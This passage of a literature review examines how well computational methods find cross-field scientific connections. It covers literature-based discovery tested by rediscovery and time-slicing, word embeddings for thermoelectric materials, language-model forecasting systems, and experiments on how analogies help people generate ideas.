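A description of a finding can also leave out too much. *Discovery by Dreaming* (Zahn, Evans and Eagleman, 2026) presents a system that gives a language model findings from different fields and asks it for shared mechanisms. The paper compares three ways to store the findings. Full claims that kept their causal content matched across fields in 65 percent of cases. Triples, which reduce a finding to a subject, a relation and an object, reached 35 to 45 percent, and unstructured text did worst.

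The difference is plausible. Suppose the claim is that each molecule binding to a protein makes the next one bind more easily, so the response rises sharply above a threshold. A materials scientist might recognise the same behaviour in a material that suddenly changes state. The triple "molecule, binds to, protein" omits the effect of each binding on the next and the sharp rise above a threshold, which are what make the comparison useful.

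But the percentages are hard to interpret, because Zahn and colleagues don't report how many cases there were or how they scored them. Their other experiments show how much scoring matters. They withdrew an earlier main result after finding that language models reported a connection in 93 to 100 percent of cases under every condition, even when all the findings came from one field. In another test, a model accepted 46.7 percent of real connections between fields and 44 percent of supposedly unrelated pairs.

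Zahn and colleagues attribute the second result to scientific concepts that the unrelated pairs still shared. When they used more distant subjects, such as medieval history and the motion of galaxies, the model accepted only 8.9 percent of the pairs, which shows that it can reject absurd combinations. But a system that searches the scientific literature will mostly have to choose among pairs that share some concepts, and for those the model could barely tell real connections from false ones.

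Kulikowski's benchmark provides better-documented evidence for keeping the explanation. Matching by labels alone reached an average precision of at most 0.391, compared with 0.513 for written descriptions. This also suggests that short labels lose information needed for search, although the benchmark didn't directly compare claims with triples.

### What the rewriting leaves out

Even a good description of a computation omits much of what a researcher needs to use it. *Model templates* (Knuuttila and Loettgers, 2023) draws on the philosopher Paul Humphreys's account, in which a scientific model contains its equations, the assumptions behind them, ideas about how to correct those assumptions, an interpretation of the symbols and a justification for using the model. A fingerprint keeps only the equations and perhaps some of the assumptions.

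Knuuttila and Loettgers argue that concepts also help a model spread. The Kuramoto model, for instance, combines its equations with the general idea of oscillators that fall into step. This idea suggests where else the model might apply. Describing the model only as a set of coupled equations could make those uses harder to recognise.

Comparing formulas directly would avoid relying on a language model's paraphrase. Noichl (2023), in *How localized are computational templates?*, did this for 383,961 preprints and compared the resulting map of science with one based on words. The method needs papers whose source files contain readable formulas, so Noichl had to leave out chemistry and the social sciences. Formulas alone also don't show whether the assumptions behind them hold in a new field.

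*Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines* (Humphreys, 2019) argues that those assumptions matter most for transfer. One of its examples is relevant to the pair at rank 20 of the open search, which links highly connected networks to Zipf's law. Both involve power laws, in which a few items are very large or well connected and most are not. Preferential attachment is one process that produces a power law. Each new member of a network links to an existing member $i$ with probability $k_i/\sum_j k_j$, where $k_i$ is the number of links that member already has. Other processes can also produce power laws, so two systems may follow the same curve for different reasons.

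A researcher can still borrow the statistical method to fit the curve, but needs to know which process produced the network to predict how it will grow or what would happen if its best-connected members disappeared. Humphreys describes a direct check by Sidney Redner, who examined more than a million citations in *Physical Review*. Redner confirmed that papers attracted new citations in proportion to those they already had, but only for papers with up to a hundred citations.

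## Literature-based discovery tested by rediscovery and by later papers

Most of the tests described so far use connections that someone has already recognised. Researchers in literature-based discovery have also tried to test systems on connections that nobody had recognised when the relevant papers appeared. In a rediscovery test, a system receives only papers from before a famous discovery and must reproduce it. In time-slicing, a system makes predictions from papers published before a cut-off date, and researchers compare the predictions with later papers.

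### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Raynaud's syndrome makes small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. In 1986, Don Swanson proposed treating it with fish oil after comparing the papers on the syndrome with those on fish oil. According to Preiss (2019), in *Is automatic detection of hidden knowledge an anomaly?*, the Raynaud's papers linked the syndrome to blood viscosity (how thick the blood is), platelet aggregation (how readily platelets clump together) and vascular reactivity (how readily blood vessels narrow or widen). The fish oil papers reported that fish oil has the opposite effect on all three, but no paper had combined the two sets of findings.

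Three years later, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published a small double-blind trial of fish oil. *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery* (Preiss and Stevenson, 2017) cites it as verification. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, but not for patients whose Raynaud's accompanied another disease.

Researchers call this reasoning the A-B-C model. If A relates to B and B relates to C, then A may relate to C. In the example, A is Raynaud's, B is blood viscosity and C is fish oil. Swanson also knew the direction of each effect. A basic A-B-C program records only that two concepts are related, so it would propose a substance that thickens the blood as readily as one that thins it.

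In closed discovery, a researcher already suspects that A and C are connected and asks the system for concepts that link them. In open discovery, the researcher supplies only A, and the system follows every link to every possible C. Open discovery can find connections that nobody suspects, but it also produces far more false ones.

### Squaring a matrix

Preiss, Stevenson and Gaizauskas (2015), in *Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery*, carried out open discovery with a single calculation. Their system fills in a matrix with a row and a column for every concept. Each entry counts how often the papers relate two concepts.

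Take an invented example with five concepts in this order: Raynaud's, fish oil, blood viscosity, patient and hip replacement. Suppose the papers relate both Raynaud's and fish oil to blood viscosity, and relate "patient" to Raynaud's, fish oil and hip replacement. With 1 for a known relation, the matrix and its square are

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&1&0\\0&0&1&1&0\\1&1&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0&1\\0&0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad M^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&0&0&1\\2&2&0&0&1\\0&0&2&2&0\\0&0&2&3&0\\1&1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

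Each entry of $M^2$ counts the two-step routes between two concepts. The 2 in the first row and second column means that two concepts, blood viscosity and patient, connect Raynaud's to fish oil. A pair is a candidate discovery if its entry is positive in $M^2$ and zero in $M$. Preiss and colleagues write this as

$$\text{norm}(M^2)-\text{norm}(M)$$

where "norm" turns every positive number into 1. Leaving out each concept's match with itself, the example produces four candidates. One is Swanson's. Two connect hip replacement to Raynaud's and to fish oil, merely because all three involve patients. The fourth connects blood viscosity to patients, which is true and no discovery. If "patient" is left out of the matrix, only Swanson's candidate remains.

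General concepts cause most of the false connections because the number of pairs a concept connects grows with the square of its number of links. A concept linked to 10,000 others connects them in about 50 million pairs. Ambiguous words also cause false connections. Preiss and Stevenson point out that ventilators treat chronic obstructive lung disease, which doctors sometimes abbreviate as COLD, while rhinoviruses cause the common cold. A program that treats "cold" as one concept would connect ventilators to rhinoviruses.

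### The right answer for the wrong reason

Preiss and colleagues tested their system on seven earlier discoveries, including fish oil for Raynaud's and magnesium for migraine. They used three programs to find relations in sentences: SemRep, which specialises in medical texts, and the general-purpose ReVerb and Stanford parser. The system found all seven discoveries with SemRep and five with each of the others.

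Before Preiss and colleagues filtered the concepts, only "patient" and "volunteer helper" linked fish oil to Raynaud's. A test that checked only whether fish oil and Raynaud's were connected would have counted this as a success. Blood viscosity was missing from the links because the system's medical thesaurus lists "Raynaud disease" and "Raynaud phenomenon" as separate concepts. When Preiss and colleagues merged synonyms, blood viscosity appeared. They then excluded 70 categories of concept that rarely help with discovery, such as languages and geographic areas, and this removed "patient" and "volunteer helper".

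Preiss and Stevenson had a similar result. After they merged synonyms, the only two concepts linking fish oil and Raynaud's were "operating theatre" and "set of teeth". Filtering removed both, so the system no longer found the connection through a single intermediate concept. The filter had made the system worse by the usual standard of a rediscovery test. When they allowed two intermediate concepts, blood viscosity appeared on several routes.

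Even when a system rediscovers a known connection through good links, the result provides little information about its other proposals. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt report in *Evaluation of Literature-based Discovery Systems* that their system rediscovered the connection between migraine and magnesium as one of 545 proposals for migraine. The test gives no information about the other 544. Developers also know which answer they are looking for and can adjust a system until it produces that answer.

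Researchers have tested literature-based discovery systems on the same few discoveries for decades. Moreau, Hardiman and colleagues (2024), in *Mining impactful discoveries from the biomedical literature*, add that many of these discoveries came from literature-based discovery themselves. Testing new systems on them favours the kind of connection the method is already known to find.

### Billions of candidates

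Researchers can evaluate every proposal by time-slicing. Preiss and colleagues generated candidates from papers published from 2000 to 2005 and looked for them in papers from 2006 to 2010. They compared the three sentence-analysis programs with three simpler rules, which treat two concepts as related if they appear in the same abstract, sentence or title. Their broadest test set contains 1,964,016 concept pairs that at least one of the three programs extracted from the later papers and none had extracted before.

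| Evidence that two concepts are related | Candidate pairs | Found in later papers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same abstract | 14.6 billion | 762,474 | 0.005% | 39% |
| Same sentence | 5.7 billion | 1,104,869 | 0.02% | 56% |
| Same title | 787 million | 1,392,441 | 0.18% | 71% |
| SemRep | 198 million | 1,268,934 | 0.64% | 65% |
| ReVerb | 92 million | 1,068,498 | 1.2% | 54% |
| Stanford parser | 74 million | 885,203 | 1.2% | 45% |

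The percentages follow the usual definitions of precision and recall, which the paper's text swaps. With the abstract rule, about one candidate in 19,000 appeared in the later findings. The rule hardly narrowed the search, since its list contained more than half of the roughly 27 billion pairs that the 233,446 concepts can form. A random list of the same length would have included about as many of the later findings, or more.

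The rule based on shared abstracts produced the most candidates but found the fewest later discoveries, because the system discards any pair it already classifies as related. Many concepts appear together in an abstract before anyone reports a specific relation between them, so this rule excludes many of the pairs that researchers are about to study.

Sentence analysis raised precision more than a hundredfold, but the comparison favours it because the same three programs also created the test set. Half of all concepts in the Stanford version still had at least 685 candidate partners, a long list for a researcher to check, though the corresponding number for the abstract rule was 117,127.

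Longer chains make the problem worse. In a later test, Preiss and Stevenson generated 1.05 billion candidates from all the medical papers up to 2005, with a precision of 0.05 percent and a recall of 44 percent. Allowing a second intermediate concept added 2.7 billion candidates, but only 7,938 of these, about one in 338,000, appeared in later papers. Their most effective filter removed relations between pairs of very highly connected concepts. It cut the original 1.05 billion candidates to 131 million and raised precision to 0.16 percent, but lowered recall to 18 percent.

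### Precision depends on the test set

Preiss (2023), in *Avoiding background knowledge*, showed how much these scores depend on what counts as a later discovery. Preiss started with subject-relation-object triples that SemRep had extracted from the abstracts of papers related to COVID-19. Applying the A-B-C model to the triples from before 2021 produced 11.7 million candidates.

Many triples state only background knowledge, such as that Russia is a country or that diabetes occurs in patients. Preiss therefore trained a classifier to pick out triples that describe a paper's own contribution. Its training examples assumed that a paper states its contribution in both the abstract and the main text. Using only the triples that the classifier labelled important reduced the list to 12,512 candidates. Preiss then compared both lists with three sets of later findings:

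| Later findings | Pairs in the test set | Precision of all 11.7 million candidates | Precision of the 12,512 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medical abstracts | 1,693,799 | 0.777% | 0.408% |
| Abstracts in the COVID-19 collection | 148,036 | 0.183% | 0.304% |
| Important triples in the COVID-19 collection | 4,158 | 0.004% | 0.040% |

The unfiltered list has almost twice the precision of the filtered list on the largest test set, but only a tenth of its precision on the smallest. Preiss explains this with the candidate "at home – cancer patient", which the system derived through the concepts "complication" and "disease". Some later abstract was bound to mention a cancer patient at home, so the candidate counts as a correct prediction on the largest test set. Time-slicing therefore raises a system's score for such pairs even though they are uninformative to a researcher.

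Part of the drop in precision from 0.777 to 0.004 percent comes from the size of the test sets. The smallest has about 400 times fewer correct pairs than the largest. Even if the long list had contained every correct pair in the smallest set, its precision would have been only 0.035 percent. A precision figure from time-slicing therefore means little without the size of the test set. The filter's tenfold advantage is also less certain than it looks, because a precision of 0.040 percent on 12,512 candidates amounts to five correct pairs, and the same classifier selected both the input and the test set.

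Scores can be low even without errors in extracting relations from text. In the 2019 paper, Preiss used relations that specialists had entered in a medical thesaurus by hand. The largest experiment produced 5.7 million candidates, but the later version of the thesaurus contained only 24,772 new pairs, so at most 0.4 percent could count as correct. Some of the new pairs were trivial, such as one between a miconazole cream and miconazole. Preiss rules out the possibility of false candidates because specialists had checked the original relations, but two true relations don't guarantee a third. For example, the fact that Raynaud's and hip replacement both involve patients is no reason to connect them.

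### Which later papers contain a discovery

A candidate that no later paper mentions may still be true, because researchers may not have tested it yet or may consider it too obvious to publish. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt therefore describe time-sliced precision as a lower bound. This description is right if every match with a later paper is a discovery, but many matches are not discoveries.

Moreau and colleagues checked by hand whether pairs of medical terms that time-slicing would count as discoveries were real ones. After removing generic terms and pairs of near-synonyms, they took the 9,092 most frequent new pairs from 1990 to 2020. One researcher searched Google Scholar for 100 random pairs and the 100 most frequent, without knowing which list each pair came from, and looked for evidence of a significant and non-trivial finding. Excluding unclear cases, 29.8 percent of the random pairs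 and 17.8 percent of the most frequent were real discoveries. The pandemic had made pairs such as coronavirus and emotional stress among the most frequent.

These percentages come from a single judge with strict criteria and apply to pairs that appear together in at least 100 papers. They still suggest that most of the "discoveries" in a simple time-sliced test set are not real discoveries. Time-sliced precision can be too low because it counts true but untested links as errors, or too high because it counts trivial pairs as successes, and these two errors may not cancel out.

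Moreau and colleagues propose counting only pairs whose association in the literature rises sharply, since an important finding usually leads to more papers. In the same hand check, 44.3 percent of a random sample of these pairs and 38.3 percent of the top hundred were real discoveries. This is an improvement, but more than half the pairs still failed, and the criterion restricts the test to discoveries that became popular. Moreau and colleagues acknowledge that rarely mentioned relations may be the ones researchers most often overlook and most need help finding.

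### Word embeddings and thermoelectric materials

The best evidence that vectors can anticipate discoveries comes from materials science. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) used only the text of 3.3 million abstracts to search for new thermoelectric materials, which turn differences in temperature into electricity.

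They trained Word2vec, a small neural network that learns to predict which words appear near a given word. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings, which here are lists of 200 numbers. For instance, the five materials closest to a well-known battery material were all used for the same part of a battery. The model treats a material's formula as a word, so it can also compare a material with the word "thermoelectric".

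Tshitoyan and colleagues ranked materials by this similarity and counted a material as a prediction if it had never appeared in an abstract with "thermoelectric" or a related term. One highly ranked material, CsAgGa₂Se₄, was close to "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "photovoltaic applications". Chalcogenides are a class of compounds that includes many good thermoelectrics, and materials used in solar cells often have suitable properties too. The method therefore resembles the A-B-C model with many linking words, each with its own weight. A word like "patient", which appears in many different contexts, would presumably have little effect on the ranking.

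Their first check used another group's physical calculations of the power factor, one component of thermoelectric performance, for about 48,000 compounds. Of these, 7,663 appeared in the abstracts but never with a thermoelectric term. The ten that ranked highest by embedding had an average power factor of 40.8 microwatts per centimetre per kelvin squared, compared with 11.5 for all 7,663 and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. This is evidence about the materials themselves, because the calculations don't depend on which materials researchers choose to study. But it covers only ten predictions and one component of performance.

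Next, they compared the ranking with laboratory measurements of 83 materials. Its rank correlation with the measured power factors was 0.59, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. The ranking from physical calculations had a correlation of 0.31. However, researchers had already measured these materials as thermoelectrics, and the abstracts may have reported the results. The comparison shows that embeddings can summarise what researchers have written about a material's quality, which is easier than predicting that quality.

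The third check was a form of time-slicing. Tshitoyan and colleagues trained separate models on the abstracts available before each year from 2001 to 2018 and took the top 50 predictions from each. On average, these materials were eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to appear in a paper with a thermoelectric term within five years. Most thermoelectrics need a band gap, which is a range of energies that electrons can't have. Compared with a random material that has a band gap, the predicted materials were three times as likely to appear in such a paper. Much of the advantage therefore comes from a simple criterion that any specialist would apply.

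The top five predictions from abstracts before 2009 had mixed fates:

| Material | What happened later |
|---|---|
| CuGaTe₂ | A paper reported it in 2012, and it is now among the best thermoelectrics |
| ReS₂ and CdIn₂Te₄ | Papers suggested them as good thermoelectrics about eight or nine years after the prediction |
| HgZnTe and SmInO₃ | Nobody had studied them as thermoelectrics by 2019 |

CuGaTe₂ is an impressive success, but this kind of test measures whether later papers mention a material in connection with thermoelectrics, not how well the material performs. A material that researchers tested and found to be poor would still count as a success if their paper mentioned thermoelectrics. HgZnTe and SmInO₃ count as failures, but researchers may have avoided them whatever their performance, because HgZnTe contains toxic mercury and SmInO₃ contains expensive elements.

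Anubhav Jain, one of the researchers, told Berkeley Lab that the algorithm can find "things that people should study but haven't studied so far". The historical test shows that it finds things people go on to study. The two groups overlap if researchers choose well, but a model trained on text also learns researchers' habits, such as which materials are fashionable or easy to make. The score estimates how likely a material's name is to appear in an abstract with the word "thermoelectric". The 2022 system likewise treats the cosine between a material and a property as a sign of scientific merit. To test whether a high score reflects merit or only researchers' habits, researchers could measure the top-ranked materials that nobody has studied, along with an equal number that specialists choose by band gap and chemical class.

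### Forecasting systems in 2026

Newer systems use language models to write whole hypotheses, which makes it harder to decide whether a later paper confirms one. In *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model follow 50 topics in machine learning, updating its notes every two months and proposing about three hypotheses each time. A different language model compared the hypotheses with later papers and scored each match from 1 to 10, with 6 or higher counting as a hit.

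Hits made up 5.8 percent of the hypotheses, compared with 3.0 percent when a model received all the papers at once. Tao and colleagues also report that 72 percent of topics had at least one hit, but this higher figure follows almost entirely from the number of attempts. With 17.3 hypotheses per topic and a 5.8 percent chance for each, about 64 percent of topics would have a hit if every hypothesis succeeded or failed independently.

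One hit predicted a method combining three current techniques for training language models from human preferences. A paper with a similar combination appeared 15 months later. The hypothesis drew on four recent papers that were already heading in this direction, so the prediction was perhaps not hard to make. Hypotheses based on several papers reaching similar conclusions were hits in 3.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.8 percent for those based on contradictory findings. A version of the system whose hypotheses another language model rated as more original had a hit rate of 1.4 percent. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on such forecasts could encourage researchers to crowd into popular directions, where one more project adds least.

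In *Evidence-Grounded Frontier Mapping and Agentic Hypothesis Generation in Nanomedicine*, Viviers, de Bruin and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to find sparse regions between groups of papers on medical uses of nanoparticles. A language model then proposed ideas to connect the groups, using only papers from before 2020. For each of 195 test cases, the researchers checked whether a search based on the idea returned a particular later paper.

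| Outcome | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The chosen later paper was in the first ten results, and no paper from before 2020 matched strongly | 10.8% |
| Only other later papers matched | 61.0% |
| A paper from before 2020 matched strongly | 27.7% |
| Nothing matched | 0.5% |

Viviers and colleagues interpret the 61.0 percent to mean that the system often reached the right area of future research. But the category includes matches rated "background only" on their own scale, and only one idea in 195 matched nothing. In a large field, almost any sensible proposal will resemble some paper from the following six years. The figure would be more informative if compared with the result for ideas about randomly chosen regions, or for ideas that restate a popular topic.

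The 10.8 percent leaves out cases in which an older paper also matched strongly. With those included, the chosen paper was in the first ten results in 15.9 percent of cases. Both figures are higher than a user could expect, because the system wrote several ideas for each case and the researchers kept the one whose search ranked the chosen paper highest. They describe this as an upper bound, since nobody can make that selection before the paper exists. The two figures for the ideas they did not keep were 3.6 and 5.4 percent.

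Better forecasting did not go with higher ratings for importance. By the stricter measure, the system recovered the chosen paper most often for biosensors, in 27 percent of cases, and never for vaccines. Yet specialists who didn't know these results rated the biosensor ideas 1.9 out of 5 for importance on average, and the vaccine ideas 2.8. Hindsight may explain part of this, because an idea that was important in 2019 can look ordinary once others have published it.

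*Hakken* (Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores. It combines a language model with a graph of 254,806 biomedical concepts that records when each relation first appeared. On relations first reported after 2020, the model reached 84 percent precision and 67 percent recall, both averaged with more weight on common types of relation.

These numbers can't be compared with the fractions of a percent in the Preiss studies. Choosing relation types at random gave a precision of 18 percent, although at most one pair of concepts in about 4,500 has any recorded relation in the whole graph. The test therefore evidently used pairs that were far more likely than average to be related. The model's main task was to pick which of 23 types of relation applied, which is much easier than finding the related pairs among some 32 billion.

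Besold and colleagues also made predictions from the knowledge available in 1990, 2000 and 2010, and tested them on the following decade. They report recall but not precision, because a prediction that nobody has published yet may still be correct. A system can raise its recall by predicting more, so they compared the model's recall with the recall after shuffling its scores. The shuffled scores had a recall of about 24 percent, well below the model's, so the model's scores do carry information about later findings. But the same result implies that roughly a quarter of the scores were high enough to count as predictions, which leaves a great many candidates to test.

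For research on ageing, the system produced 1.5 million hypotheses above its confidence threshold. After further filtering, biologists chose three for laboratory tests because they found them interesting and plausible. Besold and colleagues report that two were confirmed, but this is weak evidence about the accuracy of the remaining 1.5 million.

One of the two also shows that an experiment can support a predicted connection without establishing its direction, which a drug developer would need to know. The system had predicted that the protein RAF1 reduces the activity of TNF, a gene involved in inflammation. TNF activity rose when the laboratory added a RAF1 inhibitor, consistent with the prediction. However, the researchers also saw signs that the inhibitor had activated RAF1, as some inhibitors do. If so, more active RAF1 went with more TNF activity, the opposite of the prediction.

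## Experiments with people who are given analogies

Time-slicing shows whether researchers later published on a predicted connection, but not whether reading the prediction would have given anyone an idea. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied the second question by giving people analogies and recording what they do with them. Their experiments also show that people need help finding analogies, because human memory, like many embeddings, tends to retrieve things that are superficially similar.

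### What comes to mind and what seems sound

Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, measured separately which stories people are reminded of and which they consider good matches. In their first experiment, 30 students read 32 short stories. About a week later, they read 18 new stories and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. They then rated pairs of earlier and new stories on how well conclusions from the earlier story would carry over to the new one.

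One of the original stories is about a hawk named Karla. A hunter whose arrows have no feathers shoots at her and misses. She gives him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. Each student read one of three new versions:

| Type of match | New story | Originals recalled | Soundness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | An eagle gives a sportsman feathers so that he will promise not to attack, but he shoots her with a bolt that carries them | 78% | 2.80 |
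| Analogy | A country survives a badly aimed missile attack and offers to sell the attacker computers, and the attacker promises peace | 44% | 4.40 |
| Similar events only | A country sells its neighbour computers in return for a promise of peace, but the neighbour uses them to guide its missiles | 25% | 2.74 |

The percentages and ratings are averages over all 18 sets of stories. Surface matches produced reminders most often, but the students rated them as not much sounder than stories that shared only separate events. The correlation between how often a pair produced a reminder and how sound the students rated it was 0.15, which is not clearly different from zero.

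The instructions may have influenced the ratings, because they described a spurious match as one with a superficial resemblance. In later experiments, Gentner and colleagues removed this hint and also collected ratings from people who hadn't done the memory task. Shared relations still determined which matches seemed sound. In another experiment, people could pick out matches by their relations from a set of options, so they had evidently stored the relations but didn't use them to search their memories. Gentner and colleagues modelled this with a program that retrieves in two stages, like a retriever followed by a reranker.

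Gentner and colleagues also recount experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak on a medical puzzle. A doctor must destroy a tumour with rays that would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak beams at the tumour from different directions, which about 10 percent of people work out unaided. About 30 percent solved it after reading a story about soldiers converging on a fort, and about 75 percent did when they were also told that the story might help. Many people therefore had a useful analogy in memory but didn't think of it, so a system that merely showed it to them at the right moment could help a great deal.

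Experts do better, at least within their own field. In *Analogy Generation in Science Experts and Novices*, Goldwater, Gentner and colleagues (2021) asked people to complete the sentence "A balloon floating is like ___ because ___". Balloons float because they are less dense than the surrounding air, and density differences also underlie much of plate tectonics, a central theory in geoscience. A second sentence, about catching a cold, was unrelated to geoscience. Half the tasks gave no guidance, and the others asked for an analogy based on a shared cause.

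| Group | Balloon, no guidance | Balloon, asked for causes | Cold, no guidance | Cold, asked for causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert geoscientists | 79% | 79% | 8% | 55% |
| Less experienced geoscientists | 48% | 54% | 13% | 51% |
| Vision scientists | 4% | 71% | 18% | 86% |
| People without a science or engineering degree | 3% | 16% | 8% | 36% |

The figures are the proportion of answers based on a shared cause, which for the balloon also had to be correct. Expert geoscientists thought of density without guidance. Most vision scientists could also explain the balloon this way, but only when asked for causes. The geoscientists had no such advantage with the cold.

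The gap between the two groups of scientists may be somewhat exaggerated. The geoscientists did the task at a geoscience conference, where their own field was presumably on their minds. The unguided version of the vision scientists' task included a sample answer that compared a car accident to being a pool ball, "because everything is out of your control", and this may have steered them away from physical causes.

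Like the vision scientists, a researcher whose problem another field has already solved may be able to understand the connection but is unlikely to think of it. Interest in the material doesn't seem to solve this problem. Goldwater and colleagues describe an experiment by Trench and Minervino with films that people had seen many times. People used a film's plot in 70 percent of trials when a new problem resembled it both on the surface and in structure, but in 15 percent when only the structure matched.

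### Similar purpose, different mechanism

A search for useful analogies can't simply look for distant texts, because most of them are irrelevant. Hope, Chan and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerating Innovation Through Analogy Mining*, addressed this by giving each product two embeddings, one for its purpose (what it is for) and one for its mechanism (how it works). For a product $i$ with purpose $p_i$ and mechanism $m_i$, the search looks for a product $j$ that solves

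$$\min_j\ d_p(p_i,p_j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d_m(m_i,m_j)\ge t$$

Here $d_p$ and $d_m$ are the distances between purposes and between mechanisms, and $t$ is the smallest acceptable difference in mechanism. The result should do nearly the same job in a different way.

The researchers used 8,500 product ideas from the website Quirky. They paid online workers to mark the words in each description that concerned the product's purpose and those that concerned its mechanism. They then averaged the embeddings of the most distinctive marked words, separately for purpose and mechanism, and trained a neural network to predict both averages from an unmarked description. For a yogurt maker, the words closest to the predicted purpose included "food" and "produce", and those closest to the predicted mechanism included "heat", "pump" and "steel".

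This representation is much simpler than the networks of relations in structure-mapping theory, which makes it practical for thousands of informal descriptions. But it doesn't record why a mechanism works, so it can't show whether the mechanism would work in another product.

To test whether such matches help people, Hope and colleagues asked 38 online workers to redesign existing products, such as a phone case that charges the phone. Each worker spent one minute on a product without help and six more with twelve other products as inspiration. Every worker did this under three conditions, with different products. The inspirations had similar purposes but varied mechanisms in one condition, came from an ordinary search for similar wording in another, and were random in the third. Five graduate students judged the ideas. A good idea had to use a different mechanism from the original product,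 achieve the same purpose and be possible with existing technology.

| Inspirations | Good according to at least two judges | Good according to at least three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Similar purpose, varied mechanisms | 46% | 38% |
| Random products | 37% | 22% |
| Products with similar wording | 30% | 21% |

For the phone case, the purpose-based search found a suit that generates electricity as its wearer moves, while the ordinary search found other phone accessories. One worker who saw the suit proposed a case powered by movement.

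The purpose-based inspirations helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain. With adjustment for differences between workers and products, an idea from someone given these inspirations had an estimated 71 percent chance of being good by the two-judge standard (confidence interval 48 to 87 percent), compared with 28 percent or less in the other two conditions. The definition of a good idea also favoured this method, because it required a new mechanism and the method was designed to show people varied mechanisms.

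The random products prompted at least as large a share of good ideas as the products that resembled the original, although nobody had chosen them for any connection to the task. Because no group worked without inspirations for the full time, the experiment can't show whether random products helped people or similar products held them back by keeping their attention on familiar designs.

### From products to research papers

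In 2018 Joel Chan and colleagues applied the same approach to research papers in a system called SOLVENT. *Analogy Search Engine* (2018), a project that used SOLVENT's data, describes 2,071 abstracts divided into background, problem, mechanism, method and findings, with separate embeddings for these parts. A search can then require two papers to be close in purpose and distant in mechanism.

*Augmenting Scientific Creativity with an Analogical Search Engine* (Kang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) reports that SOLVENT found more analogies when it compared purposes and mechanisms than when it compared embeddings of whole abstracts. The main obstacle was labelling the abstracts. SOLVENT relied on paid workers, who agreed with experts on about 70 percent of the markings.

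Kang and colleagues trained a network to do the marking and applied it to 1.7 million papers. They dropped the requirement for distant mechanisms from their search because papers with similar purposes already varied enough in their methods. Six doctoral researchers in engineering then looked for ideas for their own projects. Each read about 30 abstracts from this search and 15 from an ordinary keyword search, thinking aloud about each one. The abstracts were in random order, and the researchers did not know which search had found them.

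Two members of the team, who also didn't know the source of each paper, sorted the ideas into direct applications, which closely followed the paper, and creative adaptations, which needed substantial changes and often came from an unfamiliar field.

| Outcome | Purpose-based search | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Creative adaptation | 53 (32%) | 10 (12%) |
| Direct application | 3 (2%) | 16 (19%) |
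| Any new idea | 56 (34%) | 26 (31%) |

The two searches therefore prompted new ideas at nearly the same rate but of different kinds. Kang and colleagues emphasise that the purpose-based search led to 5.3 times as many creative adaptations as the keyword search, but the researchers who took part read twice as many papers from the purpose-based search. Per paper, the ratio is about 2.7. These researchers rated the keyword papers as more useful to them, so they may not choose a purpose-based search unprompted.

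### Why a partial match helped most

Kang and colleagues then compared each paper's purpose with the researcher's problem. A full match shared both the general goal and the details, a partial match shared only the general goal, and the remaining papers shared neither. Of the full matches found by the keyword search, 68 percent led to direct applications and none led to creative adaptations. Partial matches led to creative adaptations in 21 percent of cases when they came from the keyword search and in 47 percent when they came from the purpose-based search.

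One researcher was trying to move heat through semiconductors at the nanometre scale. A paper on heat transfer between metal surfaces was close to the researcher's work and provided a technique to apply directly. A paper on the fins that cool electronic devices matched the goal but was about much larger objects. It prompted the idea of building nanoscale fins that would absorb heat and convert it into mechanical energy.

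This example suggests why an intermediate match works. The shared goal gives a researcher a reason to keep reading and something to work with. Because the details differ, the researcher cannot copy the method unchanged, as they could with a complete match. Deciding what to keep and what to replace may lead them to question an assumption, such as how large a fin must be.

Part of the result follows from the definitions, however. An idea was more likely to count as a creative adaptation if the researcher expressed uncertainty or unfamiliarity, and researchers are unlikely to express either about a paper that matches in every detail. The team also relied on the researchers' comments to decide whether the details matched, so the two measures weren't fully independent. The degree of match can't explain everything, because partial matches from the purpose-based search did more than twice as well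 as those from the keyword search.

Of the partial matches from the purpose-based search, 38 percent led to no idea and weren't worth reading even as background. So although a moderate mismatch can help, a system still needs a way to identify which mismatches will. Kang, Mysore and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Scientific Creativity with Retrieval across Knowledge Domains*, found a related problem in case studies with three materials scientists. Their system searched papers from other areas for sentences similar to one the scientist had chosen. It could match the topic but miss the direction of an effect, for example by offering someone who wanted safer batteries a paper on making electrolytes more flammable.

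### Random sources for everyday products

In the experiments described so far, a search program chose most of the analogies based on some kind of similarity. Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) assigned them at random in *Serendipity by Design*. They asked 140 people to invent a new feature for each of ten products, including a backpack, a car and a desk. Half the ideas came from people who had to describe a property of an assigned source, such as an octopus, a pickle or a hospital, and then apply it to the product. The other half came from people who had to identify a need that existing products don't meet and propose a solution. Seven language models from 2024 and 2025 did both tasks.

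The experiment produced 2,800 ideas. The researchers had one of the models, o3, rewrite them all in a common style without mentioning the source or the need. They recruited 1,002 people to rate the ideas from 1 to 5 and excluded 108 who failed attention checks.

People's ideas averaged 2.93 for originality with an assigned source and 2.57 without one. The language models' ideas were more original than people's in both conditions, but assigned sources didn't make them more original on average. When the source was close to the product, the models did slightly better if they worked from a user need.

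People's ideas were more feasible overall than the models'. Across all ideas, originality and feasibility had a correlation of −0.74, so ideas that seemed more original usually seemed less possible to build. This suggests that sources that make ideas more original will often make them less feasible too, but the correlation doesn't measure the effect of the sources themselves.

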